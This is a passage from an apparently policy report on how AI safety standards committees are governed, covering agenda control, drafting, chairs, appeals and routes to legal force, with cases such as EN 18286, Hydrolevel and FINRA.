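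Earlier theorists believed that a chair had much less power over members who think ahead. *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes* (1987) showed that this conclusion depended on considering only one type of agenda. Congress and many committees also use other types, which give whoever sets the agenda more influence, even over these members.

### Plott and Levine's flying club

Charles Plott and Michael Levine tested agenda control on a large flying club they belonged to, as they describe in *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978). The club had to choose a fleet of aircraft by majority vote at a single meeting. Preliminary talks had narrowed hundreds of thousands of possible fleets to a few hundred. Plott and Levine had their own preferences and a chance to shape the agenda.

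Plott and Levine broke the decision into a sequence of questions. Each question divided the remaining fleets into two groups, and the members voted on which group to keep. A member whose favourite fleet was in one group and whose second and third choices were in the other had to guess how later votes would go. The club ended up with the kind of fleet that Plott and Levine wanted.

That fleet might have won anyway, so Plott and Levine also ran laboratory experiments. They paid participants according to which option their group chose, and different participants earned different amounts from the same option. This meant they knew everyone's preferences, which they could only estimate in the club. They gave groups different agendas, and most groups chose the option their agenda was designed to produce.

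Plott and Levine concluded that an agenda can control a group's decision "within a range of circumstances", but said they did not yet know the limits of that range. Participants in their experiments didn't know what the others stood to earn, so they could hardly plan ahead. Representatives of AI developers would know far more about each other's positions, and their employers can pay lawyers to study the procedure. The experiments are good evidence that the order of questions can matter, but the effect is probably weaker among professionals.

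The large standards bodies are also less exposed to this problem at the final stage, because they put a whole text to a yes-or-no ballot, which is closer to Romer and Rosenthal's model. The order of questions matters more in the working groups, where members settle one clause after another. It could also matter a lot at the White House accord's meetings, which still have no announced procedure. Members should ask why if a chair reveals the order of votes only at the meeting or changes it after hearing the discussion.

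### Whose text comes first

A committee usually starts from an existing text. The quickest way to write a containment standard is to edit a test that one developer already uses. That developer will then comply on the day the committee adopts the standard, while its rivals may have to rebuild their systems.

The base text also becomes the default during drafting, so it stays unless someone wins enough support to change it. With the five members at 20, 30, 40, 60 and 80 again, if three votes are enough to change the text, only a base text at 40 survives. If a change needs four votes, any base text from 30 to 60 survives. If it needs all five, any base text from 20 to 80 does. Drafting by consensus therefore gives a large advantage to whoever wrote the first version, even though it seems fair to everyone in the room.

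JTC 21 had to choose between international texts and its own. In 2024 it declined to develop its standards on risk management and trustworthiness jointly with ISO and IEC because of "the specificities of the European context", according to ETUC. It wrote a separate European standard for quality management, EN 18286, because the existing international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, doesn't cover everything the AI Act requires. It let ISO and IEC lead the work on logging events in AI systems.

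Drafting a new text was probably slower for JTC 21 than adapting ISO/IEC 42001. But if JTC 21 had used ISO/IEC 42001 as its base text, members who wanted the AI Act's extra protections would have had to argue for each addition.

SAFA's planners face the same choice. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic write SAFA's first standards from their own policies, a developer that gets a seat two years later will have to argue for changes to a text that its competitors already follow. Opening the membership later won't fully correct this unless the committee also lets new members reopen the original clauses.

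### Answering more than a thousand comments

The person who answers the comments on a draft has a good deal of power. The public consultation on EN 18286 closed in January 2026 with 1,288 comments, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). The project editor proposed a reply to each. Members who disagreed with a reply could ask the working group to reconsider it, and the group set aside five days in London in March for these requests.

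The group had to sort the comments somehow, because discussing them all in five eight-hour days would have left less than two minutes for each. But under this procedure, the editor's reply stands unless someone notices it, disagrees and files a request in time.

Members can have little time to request reconsideration of an editor's replies. For the draft on logging, transparency and human oversight, the replies went out in December 2025, requests were due by 4 January, and the working group reviewed them on 7 and 9 January. A deadline just after Christmas is hardest on groups with only one expert. The whole committee was under pressure to finish, so the dates don't suggest bad faith. Members do use the procedure, filing more than 400 requests on the risk management draft.

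An editor can also affect the result by how they group comments. Suppose 40 people say that 200 runs of a containment test are too few and suggest numbers from 300 to 1,000. The editor could accurately report broad agreement that the number should rise, or could just as accurately list eight different proposals, note that none has majority support, and leave the number at 200.

The replies "out of scope" and "for the next version" are worth watching for because they reject a comment without answering it. If a high share of one interest category's comments get these replies, that suggests the editor is controlling the text and not just tidying it. Outsiders can't calculate that share for JTC 21 because its projects are confidential while in progress.

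### Ruling subjects out

A standard's scope clause is usually one paragraph at the front, but it can matter more than any threshold. A containment standard that applies only to "models released to the public" would not cover escapes during testing, like those of 2026.

JTC 21's draft standard on bias covers bias "not intended by the AI provider or AI deployer". Read literally, this excludes a disparity that a company deliberately built into its system. Other laws may well forbid that disparity, but an auditor who checked only the standard could pass the system.

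Subjects can also drop off the agenda when a group postpones them. Working group members had contributed material for a catalogue of AI risks, but the group set the catalogue aside to finish the risk management standard sooner. It planned to return to the catalogue in 2026. By July 2026, the committee was working on a risk checklist as a technical report, a type of document that sets no requirements.

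On 30 September 2025, the Technical Board that oversees CEN and CENELEC's work stopped JTC 21 from registering any new proposal that wasn't directly linked to the Commission's request, as ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reported. The freeze applies until the requested standards have been through public consultation and the working groups have dealt with the comments. It was a sensible way to use scarce experts, but it also kept the committee from discussing new subjects outside the Commission's request, however many members wanted to.

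### The October 2025 shortcut

The Technical Board acted because the AI Act's standards were very late. The Commission had asked for them in May 2023 and set a deadline of April 2025, which it later moved to August 2026. A presentation by JTC 21's secretariat in the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025) attributed the difficulties to technical complexity, the time needed to reach consensus, and the many experts who had never drafted a standard.

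At a meeting on 14–16 October 2025, CEN and CENELEC adopted two exceptional measures, explained in their *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*. They asked JTC 21 to set up a small drafting group of experts already active in the work. The group would finish six of the most delayed drafts, then send them to the working groups "for information and final comments". CMS's *Speed vs Safety* (2025) reported that the fast-tracked drafts dealt with trustworthiness, datasets and bias.

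They also shortened the approval process. Normally, the national standards bodies vote and comment on a draft in a public consultation called the Enquiry. The committee revises the text, and the national bodies vote again on the final version. Under the October measure, a draft that passed the Enquiry could skip this last vote. The committee would publish the standard and deal with any comments in the next version.

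The leaders of several AI standards projects objected in a letter and asked for the consensus process back. According to MLex's *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process* (2025), they argued that giving the drafts to handpicked experts broke CEN and CENELEC's internal rules and the core principles of standardisation. Project leaders normally control these drafts, so they were also defending their own position.

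CEN and CENELEC replied that the measures were exceptional and temporary, and that every draft would still go through the working groups and the Enquiry. The Commission supported them and blamed the delays largely on a shortage of technical expertise. JTC 21's chair then worked with the project leaders and the heads of the working groups on a plan that took the concerns into account.

The objectors had a good point about the small group. A working group that gets a nearly finished text for "final comments" faces something much closer to a take-it-or-leave-it choice than one that writes the text itself. The Enquiry limits this problem because the national bodies can still reject the draft, but skipping the last vote weakens the Enquiry. A national body that likes most of a draft but wants one clause corrected has to either vote yes and wait for the next version, or vote no to get the correction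 now.

EN 18286 was the first of the requested standards to reach the Enquiry. It hadn't needed the small drafting group, because its working group had agreed on the text unanimously on 14 October. The national bodies still rejected it, and it fell short on both the country count and the population count. Some national bodies may have voted no to get their comments dealt with, but ETUC didn't report their reasons.

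The rejection ruled out the shortcut, so the committee had to work through the comments and hold a final vote. That vote closed on 11 June 2026, according to iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), and the revised text passed. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the standard's publication in July. It took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, exactly a year after the working group agreed on the first text.

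The other drafts were further behind. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, lists where they stood in July:

| Subject | State in July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Quality management (EN 18286) | Published |
| Competence of AI ethicists (EN 18274) | Published |
| Risk management | Draft |
| Logging, transparency and human oversight | Draft, now split into three parts |
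| Bias | Draft |
| Datasets | Draft |
| Cybersecurity | Draft |
| Conformity assessment | Draft |

In February, the trustworthiness standard also had a part on accuracy and robustness. The July sheet doesn't list one, but it covers only the major projects, so the committee may have moved the subject elsewhere.

CEN and CENELEC wanted to publish the six fast-tracked drafts by the end of 2026, but there is no public sign that they had published any by early December. EN 18286, the one standard with legal effect, went through the ordinary final vote. Fast-tracking may still have helped the other drafts, since nobody knows how late they would have been without it. But so far it has lost the committee some trust and produced no publicly known finished standard.

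The Commission's own checks also take time. It decided to assess every draft it had requested before the Enquiry, and its review of the cybersecurity draft in late 2025 led to a complete rewrite. The Commission has no vote in JTC 21, but it has considerable power over which drafts are considered ready for a vote.

### Safeguards

The most useful protection is a right to force a vote on an amendment. Suppose three votes are enough to pass a proposal, the default is 0 and the strict proposer puts forward 80. If any member can move to replace 80 with 40, the members at 20, 30 and 40 will vote for the change. If the lax proposer puts forward 20, the members at 40, 60 and 80 will vote to replace it with 40. The committee adopts 40 in both cases, so it no longer matters much who wrote the draft.

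A committee can't vote on 1,288 amendments, so it could require two members from different interest categories to back each one. It should also fix the order of the votes in advance, for example by clause number, because open amendments can bring back the cycles described above. Amendments should need only a simple majority, even if the finished standard needs two-thirds, because otherwise the base text will be almost as hard to change as before. A simple majority is safe only if no interest category holds a majority of the seats.

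Competing base texts help at an earlier stage. If two groups of members each write a draft and the committee picks one, both groups have a reason to move their drafts towards the middle member's position. An AI model can turn an outline into a full draft in minutes, so a second text now takes little work, though members still need time to compare the two. The method works badly when only one developer has ever run the kind of test the standard covers, because the rival draft may be fairer but technically poor.

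The committee should also publish every comment with the commenter's employer, the editor's reply and the reason for that reply, leaving out hazardous details. Outsiders could then measure each group's influence on the text, and members could more easily spot replies they want to challenge. A minimum period for challenges, say four weeks outside the main holidays, would help smaller organisations most.

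Sometimes a committee has to publish a standard before it has dealt with all the comments, especially when models are changing quickly. It should then list the comments it has postponed and set a date for answering them. If it misses the date, the disputed clauses could lapse, as long as a stricter fallback replaces them. Without a fallback, members who wanted a weaker standard could get one just by waiting.

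## Appointing the chair and the secretariat

A right to force a vote on an amendment does little good if the chair rules the amendment out of order or the secretariat circulates it too late. The chair runs the meetings and decides when the members have reached agreement. At ISO and IEC, the chair can therefore influence a standard more than most people who vote on it, despite having no vote.

### What a chair decides

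The ISO/IEC rules divide the main powers as follows. The last column applies them to the invented containment test.

| Power | Who holds it at ISO and IEC | How a biased chair could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Declaring consensus | The chair, after consulting the secretariat | Move the draft forward while cloud providers still object |
| Judging whether an objection is substantial | The chair and secretariat | Note the objection in the minutes and carry on |
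| Recognising speakers and summing up | The chair | Call critics of the run count last, when people are leaving |
| Appointing editors | The proposer nominates a project leader, and the committee appoints the head of the working group | Little direct use |
| Setting deadlines | The chair, within limits | Allow eight weeks for comments on a long draft instead of 16 |
| Interpreting a published standard | The group that maintains it, once the chair and secretariat accept the question | Treat a rival's urgent question as a request for a full revision |

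The first two powers matter most. Members revise a committee draft until they reach consensus "as judged by the Chair". If some members keep objecting, the committee's leaders first decide whether the objectors are an important part of the interests concerned, and they decide case by case which interests those are. The leaders must hear a serious objection and try in good faith to resolve it, but they don't have to succeed, because under the rules sustained opposition "is not akin to a right to veto".

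A chair who is unsure can settle the matter with a two-thirds vote. At the next stage, after the national bodies have voted on a draft, the committee must discuss the draft at a meeting if two participating members disagree with what the chair decides to do with the result.

IETF chairs have more discretion because their working groups don't vote. The chairs also usually choose the editors. *On Consensus* (Resnick, 2014) explains how they should judge rough consensus. If the group has truly considered an objection and made an informed decision that it isn't serious enough to stop the work, "the chair can declare that there is rough consensus to go forward". A chair may ask people to hum for or against a proposal to gauge opinion, but the hum doesn't decide the outcome.

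Resnick argues that rough consensus depends on the reasons people give, not on how many people take each side. If 100 people support a draft and five oppose it, there may be no rough consensus, because the five may have found a flaw that nobody has answered. If five support it and 100 oppose it, there may still be rough consensus, because the 100 may have offered no new technical argument. Under this rule, the 230 people recruited for the steel conduit vote would not have affected the outcome.

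The weakness is that one unfair chair can now do what used to take 230 recruits. The method also suits factual questions better than choices about risk. Engineers can usually establish whether two devices exchange data correctly, so a chair can tell whether the group has answered an objection about that. But the number of runs in a containment test is partly a choice about risk, and a chair who ruled that the group had answered an objection to that number would be making the choice alone. An AI committee could use rough consensus for test methods, but it should vote on thresholds.

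### What the secretariat does

At ISO and IEC, a national standards body provides the secretariat for each committee and appoints its manager. The secretariat's jobs look clerical:

- preparing drafts and circulating the comments on them
- proposing what to do with a draft after comments
- writing the agenda and the minutes
- keeping projects on schedule, and suggesting which late ones to cancel
- advising the chair and project leaders on procedure
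- nominating the committee's chair

The choice of secretariat matters partly because of the minutes. Under the ISO/IEC rules, only views that someone expressed at a minuted meeting can count as sustained opposition. Only the committee manager may record a committee meeting, and must destroy the recording once the minutes are approved. If the minutes leave out an objection and nobody complains within four weeks, the objectors will struggle to show that they made it.

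The rules limit this power with deadlines. The secretariat has to send out a draft agenda 16 weeks before an in-person committee meeting and post the decisions within 48 hours after it. The committee can consider a late document only if all the participating members present agree. An AI committee that meets every month would need shorter deadlines, but it should keep the rule on late documents, since a 60-page draft that arrives the night before a meeting favours whoever wrote it.

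A secretariat must also act in an international capacity and set aside its national position, which is hard to check when a national body pays the staff. If a developer hosted an AI committee's secretariat, the developer's employees would see every rival's comments first and would nominate the chair. The warning signs would be late papers, minutes that omit dissent, and repeated nominees from the same company.

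### Private information

In *Formal Leadership in Multilateral Negotiations*, Tallberg explains why governments give a chair so much power. Negotiators hide how far they would compromise, so they can miss an agreement that would suit everyone. They let a chair manage the agenda, broker deals and represent the group because this makes agreement more likely. The chair controls procedure and has information that the others don't, and can use both for private gain.

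Suppose two developers disagree about the number of runs in the containment test. One says publicly that it will accept no more than 250, but would accept up to 400. The other publicly demands at least 500, but would accept as few as 300. Their public positions do not overlap. If each tells the chair its true limit in confidence, the chair can see that both would accept any number from 300 to 400.

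A chair who works for the first developer will propose 300, and one who works for the second will propose 400. Both developers will accept either number. Neither can tell that the chair favoured one side, because neither knows the other's limit. The chair therefore has the same advantage as the proposer in a take-it-or-leave-it vote.

Tallberg's main evidence comes from the EU, where governments used to take turns chairing the most important negotiations. Tallberg (2009) concludes that the chairs made the talks more efficient and also changed who gained from them. France, for example, chaired the treaty negotiations of 2000, which set each country's number of votes in the Council, and got as many votes as Germany, which had over 20 million more people.

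France might have got that result without holding the chair, and case studies can't show how much the position contributed. But the mechanism should apply fairly well to AI, since companies hide their limits at least as carefully as governments do.

### Who gets the leadership posts

Companies value these posts. Baron and Kanevskaia (2021), in *Competition for Leadership Positions in Standards Development Organizations*, studied the IETF and 3GPP, the partnership that writes mobile phone standards such as 5G. They collected 310,685 attendance records covering 43,209 people, going back to the 1990s, and identified Cisco, Ericsson, Huawei, Nokia and Qualcomm as the five companies that took part most.

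| Share of people in 2014–2017 | Attendees | Chairs |
|---|---|---|
| 3GPP, top five companies | 25% | 45% |
| 3GPP, top 20 companies | 52% | 82% |
| IETF, top five companies | 15% | 32% |
| IETF, top 20 companies | 20% | 37% |

These figures could mean that large companies win posts for their employees, or that they employ the best candidates. Chairs at 3GPP had attended about twice as many meetings as the average attendee. IETF chairs had each written about 12 of its published documents, compared with two for the average attendee. When Baron and Kanevskaia controlled for this kind of experience, much of the large companies' advantage disappeared.

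They then followed people who changed employers, including some whose company had merged with another, to see whether the same person became more likely to get a post. At the IETF, working for a leading company helped, though some estimates were only weakly significant. They found no consistent effect at 3GPP, which is surprising because 3GPP members openly represent companies, while people take part in the IETF as individuals.

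3GPP tries to balance its leadership. A working group elects its chair every two years by secret ballot, and a candidate normally needs 71% of the vote. The chair and vice-chair can't come from the same region or group of companies unless nobody else is available. A chair who takes a job elsewhere needs the group's agreement to stay on as chair. At the IETF, senior managers called area directors appoint the chairs, with no such rules about balance.

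Two organisations are too few to show that the balance rules made the difference. The study covers who becomes a chair but not what chairs do afterwards. It also comes from a research centre that has received money from Qualcomm and Intel. Still, an AI committee could copy 3GPP's rules with almost no effort or expense.

Even a committee that chooses its chairs purely on merit, by picking the most experienced candidate, may keep choosing them from the companies with the biggest standards teams, because people gain experience when an employer pays them to attend meetings for years. Paying civil society members to attend now also helps create qualified chairs for the future.

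Countries compete for these posts too. The United States Studies Centre found that China's leadership positions in ISO and IEC technical committees had increased five- to 17-fold over the past few decades, while the American share had levelled off or fallen. US officials have worried that chairs from Huawei and other Chinese companies could steer 5G standards. Baron and Kanevskaia's results suggest that the problem is broader, because the companies whose employees had an advantage at the IETF were based in the United States, Europe and Japan as well as China.

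ISO (2026) lists Laura Lindsay, whom ANSI nominated, as chair of JTC 1 from 2027 to 2029. JTC 1 is the parent of SC 42, the international AI committee. The list gives the national body that nominated each chair but not the chair's employer. An AI committee should publish both.

### The Hydrolevel case

The best-documented abuse of a chair's position concerned boilers. The facts come mainly from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Inc v. Hydrolevel Corporation* (1982) and from Hoke (2011), in *Standards and Anti-Competitive Behavior*.

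The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) is a non-profit that publishes safety codes. Its boiler code was technically voluntary, but 46 states had adopted it. The code required every heating boiler to have a device that cut off the fuel when the water fell to the lowest visible part of the gauge glass. Without one, a boiler could run dry or explode.

McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for these devices for decades. Hydrolevel sold a different kind, which waited briefly before cutting off the fuel, so that bubbles and surges wouldn't trigger it by mistake. In early 1971, Hydrolevel won over one of McDonnell & Miller's important customers, the Brooklyn Union Gas Company.

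John James, a vice-president of McDonnell & Miller, was vice-chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. He and his colleagues met the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, and they decided to ask ASME whether a cut-off with a time delay met the code. Hardin worked for an insurance company whose owner bought McDonnell & Miller soon afterwards. James and Hardin helped to write the question, and another McDonnell & Miller executive signed it.

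ASME's boiler committee passed the letter to Hardin to answer, unaware that he had helped to write it. A subcommittee chairman could reply without consulting the other members as long as he called the reply unofficial. Hardin wrote that a time delay gave "no positive assurance" that the water would stay above a dangerous level. An ASME employee signed the reply and sent it on the society's letterhead.

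The reply was misleading because a device with a delay can still meet the code if it starts its countdown early enough to cut off the fuel in time. McDonnell & Miller's salesmen showed the reply to customers as evidence that Hydrolevel's product was unsafe.

Hydrolevel found out about the letter in 1972 and asked for a correction. By then James had replaced Hardin as chairman. He stayed out of the subcommittee's discussion, but then helped draft a critical part of its answer. The correction confirmed that time delays were allowed if the device still acted soon enough. Customers remained wary, and Hydrolevel eventually went bankrupt.

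James's part in the original question came out at a Senate hearing, and Hydrolevel sued. McDonnell & Miller settled for $725,000 and the insurer for $75,000. ASME refused to settle because it had neither approved the scheme nor gained anything from it.

The Supreme Court ruled six to three against ASME. It held that an organisation is liable for antitrust violations by people who act with its apparent authority, meaning the organisation has led outsiders to believe they speak for it. The majority reasoned that if ASME were liable only for conduct it had approved, it would have a reason to supervise its officers as little as possible. The law journal comment *Nonprofit Associations Are Subject to Antitrust Liability* notes that the Court had never before decided whether apparent authority was enough for antitrust liability. According to Hoke, ASME had to pay $4.5 million.

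The same thing could easily happen in AI. Suppose a developer tests its models on a simulated network, and the containment standard doesn't mention simulations. A committee member who works for a rival could write an unofficial letter stating that simulations give no assurance that a model can't reach the real internet. Corporate customers would hear that the developer's test had failed to meet the standard, and they wouldn't read the standard to check.

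The current ISO/IEC procedure would make this much harder. A group of experts has to agree on each clarification, normally within four weeks of accepting the question, and ISO or IEC publishes it online. The clarification can't change what the standard requires. But a committee that revises its tests every quarter will get far more questions than a boiler committee, and will be tempted to let one person answer the easy ones. It should publish every question with the names of everyone who helped write it, and have at least two people from different interest categories approve each answer. If a company's sales staff quote a letter that isn't on the committee's website, someone has probably bypassed the procedure.

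### The EU code of practice

The EU avoided appointing chairs from companies when it wrote its code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code explains how developers of models like GPT and Claude can meet their duties under the AI Act. The European Commission's AI Office invited applications and appointed 13 experts to chair or vice-chair four working groups. It chose them for their expertise and independence, and also considered gender and geographic balance. Yoshua Bengio chaired the group on technical ways to reduce risk.

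The chairs and vice-chairs also wrote the text. Nearly 1,000 people, including developers, academics, copyright holders and civil society groups, took part in the first plenary on 30 September 2024. They could comment on the drafts but not vote on them. The chairs and vice-chairs published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025 and the final version on 10 July 2025, ten weeks after the legal deadline.

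The code was written quickly compared with JTC 21's first published standard, which came more than three years after the Commission's request. The comparison is somewhat unfair to JTC 21, because a full technical standard would have to specify many testing details that the code leaves to developers.

The safety text changed a good deal along the way. The second draft listed large-scale illegal discrimination among the risks that developers of the most capable models had to assess. The third draft moved it to a list of risks they could consider. The final version names four risks that these developers must always assess:

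- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats
- loss of control over a model
- attacks on computer systems
- harmful manipulation

They must also follow a process to identify other risks, including risks to fundamental rights. The final text restored part of what the third draft had weakened, though it did not return discrimination to the compulsory list. It also cut the number of safety commitments from 16 to ten, partly by merging them, so the count is a poor measure of strictness. Developers need independent outside evaluators, unless their model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they searched early and couldn't find anyone qualified. The second exception could become important if qualified evaluators remain scarce.

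Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl complained in 2025 that model providers had privileged access. The providers had their own workshops with the chairs, while most other participants were limited to large online meetings and written comments. The two groups also objected that consultancies helping the Commission run the process had commercial ties to AI companies. If they were right about the consultancies, the Commission had been more careful about the independence of its chairs than of its secretariat.

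The chairs had good reason to meet the developers separately, since the developers knew things about their models that nobody else did. But these meetings gave the chairs the kind of private information that Tallberg describes, and outsiders couldn't see how they used it. The chairs could have published a summary of each meeting, without trade secrets, and offered similar meetings to other groups.

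The independent chairs also depended on companies to sign the code. The list of signatories that the Commission published in August 2025 had 26 names, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. No large Chinese developer was on the list.

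A company that doesn't sign the code still has to obey the Act and show its compliance another way. This limited how much developers could gain by threatening not to sign. The threat probably still had some influence on the text, because a code that no leading developer signed would have embarrassed the Commission.

The code became more important in 2026 because the Commission's power to fine providers of general-purpose models was due to start on 2 August. The experts' job ended with the final text. The AI Office now leads the discussions with signatories about how to apply the code, so most participants who commented on the drafts have less say over what it means in practice.

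### Choosing a chair

| Chair | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' employees, in rotation | They know the models, and their employers pay them | Almost every clause affects their employer |
| A regulator | No commercial stake | May later have to judge a standard that it steered |
| An independent expert | Technical knowledge without a company to defend | Few people qualify, and most have other jobs |
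| A paid professional | Time, and skill in running meetings | May want to please whoever renews the contract |

Rotating the chair gives every developer a turn, but the turns aren't equally valuable. The first chair oversees the choice of base texts and working methods, while a later one may spend six months on minor corrections. A developer might also hold the chair while the committee is deciding on a threshold that its next model would fail. New members would have to wait years for their turn.

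Having a regulator chair the committee would avoid these problems, but political changes could disrupt the work. For example, a committee with an official as chair could have stalled when the White House's draft order did.

An independent expert is probably the best chair for a committee that writes tests, because the chair has to be able to tell whether the members have answered an objection. Independence needs checking, though, because some academics receive research money or computing power from developers, and others hope to work for one later. The reported shortlist for SAFA's chair included an investor, and anyone in that position should disclose their holdings. A committee could also bar its chair from working for a member for a year after leaving.

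A paid professional would do better as chair of a committee where the main difficulty is getting rivals to agree. The professional would need a technical adviser, and both should be paid from a fund that members can't cut, such as the levy suggested earlier. The same fund should pay for the secretariat, whichever kind of chair the committee picks.

### Terms, recusal and appeals

ISO and IEC chairs serve up to six years and can get a three-year extension, a period that spans many generations of AI models. A single three-year term would suit an AI committee better, and a chair who can't be reappointed has less reason to please the members who would decide on reappointment. The committee would lose some experience, but ISO and IEC reduce that problem by appointing a successor up to a year early, so the new chair can learn the job before starting.

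Recusal means stepping aside from a decision because of a conflict of interest. In 1972 James left the discussion but then worked on the text, which shows how a weak recusal rule fails. A proper rule would cover drafting, private conversations with staff and the choice of a replacement, as well as speaking and voting. It should apply whenever a decision affects the person's employer or one of its direct competitors. Because there are only a handful of frontier developers, a chair from one of them would have to step aside from nearly everything, which is a strong argument against appointing such a chair.

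The chair and the editor should be different people, because the chair has to judge whether the editor has dealt with the comments fairly. The EU's experts did both jobs, which probably saved time, but a participant who thought a draft had ignored their comment had to complain to the people who wrote it. A committee that combines the two jobs because it is in a hurry should have someone else check the replies to comments.

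Members also need a way to appeal when they think the chair was wrong. At ISO and IEC, a national body has eight weeks to appeal. The case goes from the subcommittee to its parent committee, then to the management board, and finally to the council board. A participating member can argue that the committee broke the rules or that its decision harms safety. Appeals about drafts must involve a question of principle or a threat to the organisation's reputation, which stops members from appealing every draft decision they disagree with.

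Eight weeks is most of a quarter, so an AI committee that replaces its test tasks four times a year would need a faster procedure. It could allow two weeks for an appeal and two more for a ruling by three outsiders whom the members chose before the dispute. The previous version of the test should stay in force until the ruling; otherwise, members could suspend a test just by appealing.

Appeals don't always reassure people that a chair is neutral. Baron and Kanevskaia report that members challenged the neutrality of IETF chairs several times, and that the appeal bodies never found a conflict of interest arising from a chair's employer. In a lawsuit against Ericsson, TruePosition claimed that 3GPP chairs who worked for its competitors had kept its technology for locating phones out of a standard. 3GPP's governing bodies found that the chair's decisions had followed the procedures. The chairs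 may well have been fair in all these cases, but the people who hear appeals inside a standards body often know the chair and share an interest in the body's reputation. An AI committee should therefore publish each ruling with its reasons so that outsiders can judge it.

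## Giving the standard legal force

Even a committee with a fair chair, a sensible voting rule and a working appeals process cannot oblige anyone to follow its standard. The obligation has to come from outside the committee, such as from a contract, a statute or the prospect of losing a lawsuit.

### Routes from text to obligation

| Route | Who has to comply | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Contract among members | Members, until they leave | The committee, by suing or expelling them |
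| Reference in a law | Every company the law covers | A regulator |
| Purchase rule | Companies that want to sell to that buyer | The buyer |
| Approval by an agency | Every company the agency oversees | The committee, the agency or both |
| Presumption of conformity | Nobody, but compliance makes it easier to satisfy the law | A regulator |
| Evidence of reasonable care | Nobody in advance | A court, after someone has suffered harm |

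A contract is the quickest route because it needs no legislation. The big payment card networks founded a council that writes a security standard for card data. The networks impose it on banks by contract, and the banks impose it on shops. A shop that refuses may lose the ability to take cards. SAFA, the body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning, would have no comparable power over developers, because a company expelled for failing a containment test could still sell the same model.

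A law that refers to a standard also binds companies that never joined the committee. US federal regulations have to cite a specific edition, so a revised standard has no legal effect until the agency updates the reference. This stops a private committee from changing the law on its own, but a rule that cites a test revised every quarter could be out of date within three months. An agency could avoid this by citing the test method but not the individual tasks.

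Federal policy also directs agencies, in both purchasing and regulation, to prefer standards from bodies that are open and balanced and offer due process and appeals. A closed group of three developers would have trouble meeting those criteria, so SAFA's planners have a practical reason to adopt rules like ANSI's.

California's SB 53 already gives shared standards some indirect force. It requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that explains how they take account of recognised standards and industry best practice. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for breaking its own framework. If a developer wrote SAFA's containment test into its framework, California could fine it for skipping the test, although the developer could still remove the test by amending the framework and publishing its reasons.

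Courts can use a standard even if no law mentions it. Someone who sues a developer for negligence has to show that the developer didn't take reasonable care, and a widely used standard is good evidence of what careful companies do. Meeting the standard isn't a complete defence, though. In *The T. J. Hooper* (1932), a US appeals court held tug owners liable for barges lost in a storm, because the tugs had no working radios to pick up weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court ruled that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt an obvious precaution. Developers who follow a weak AI standard could likewise be found negligent, even if every other developer follows it too.

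Prosecutors may also take voluntary commitments into account. On 3 December 2026 the Justice Department published guidance on how it will assess companies' use of AI, which cites the White House accord's call for rigorous internal controls. *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026) reports that prosecutors may give a company credit for a serious risk programme even if it failed to prevent misconduct. But the guidance creates no new obligations and requires no particular test, so a shared standard would help a company mainly by giving it something concrete to show prosecutors.

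### How FINRA's rules become binding

FINRA, the brokerage regulator that SAFA's planners took as their model, relies on agency approval. US law requires nearly all brokers who deal with the public to join it, so expulsion puts a firm out of business. FINRA's rules go through these steps:

1. Staff draft a rule, often after asking for public comments, and FINRA's board approves it.
2. FINRA files the rule with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and explains its purpose and its effect on competition.
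3. The SEC publishes the filing and invites comments, usually for 21 days.
4. Within 45 days of publication, or 90 if it extends the deadline, the SEC approves the rule, rejects it or opens proceedings to decide whether to reject it.
5. If it opens proceedings, it has to decide within 240 days of publication at the latest.

If the SEC misses its deadline for deciding on a rule FINRA proposes, the rule takes effect automatically. The SEC has to approve any proposed rule that is consistent with the securities laws, so it can't reject one merely because it would have written something better. But it can add to, delete or change FINRA's rules through a separate procedure.

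An AI body that revised its tests every quarter couldn't wait 240 days for each new version. FINRA's fees and administrative rules take effect as soon as it files them, and the SEC then has 60 days to suspend them. An AI body could replace test tasks this way and send threshold changes through the full procedure.

FINRA's by-laws reserve ten board seats for the industry. Small, medium and large firms elect governors to seven of these seats, and the board fills the other three from particular kinds of business. Public governors, who can't have significant business ties to brokers, must outnumber the industry governors. Nguyen and colleagues point to persistent concerns that this isn't enough, because public governors' conflicts of interest can change over time and draw the board away from public priorities. An AI body should therefore check its public members' ties when it appoints them and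 every year afterwards.

The evidence on FINRA's performance is mixed. The economists Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru studied every US financial adviser from 2005 to 2015 and found that 7% had a record of misconduct (*The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, 2019). Advisers with a record were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. About half lost their jobs after misconduct, but 44% of those found another job in the industry within a year. FINRA had the power to bar these advisers but mostly left the decision to employers.

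However, the study was possible only because FINRA makes brokers' disciplinary records public. There is also no comparison group of similar brokers under a government regulator. An internal review in 2009 found that FINRA had missed several chances to investigate Allen Stanford's multibillion-dollar fraud, but the SEC had also missed many warnings about both Stanford and Bernard Madoff. FINRA's record shows that a supervised industry body can produce detailed rules and useful data. It is much weaker evidence that such a body will act against its own members, especially since FINRA was also slow to use its power to restrict high-risk firms.

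### The power to order a standard

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees the electricity body NERC, also decides whether to approve NERC's standards. NERC files a standard with FERC after its members pass it in a weighted ballot and its board adopts it. FERC approves the standard if it is reasonable, not unduly discriminatory and in the public interest, and otherwise sends it back with reasons. FERC can't rewrite the text itself.

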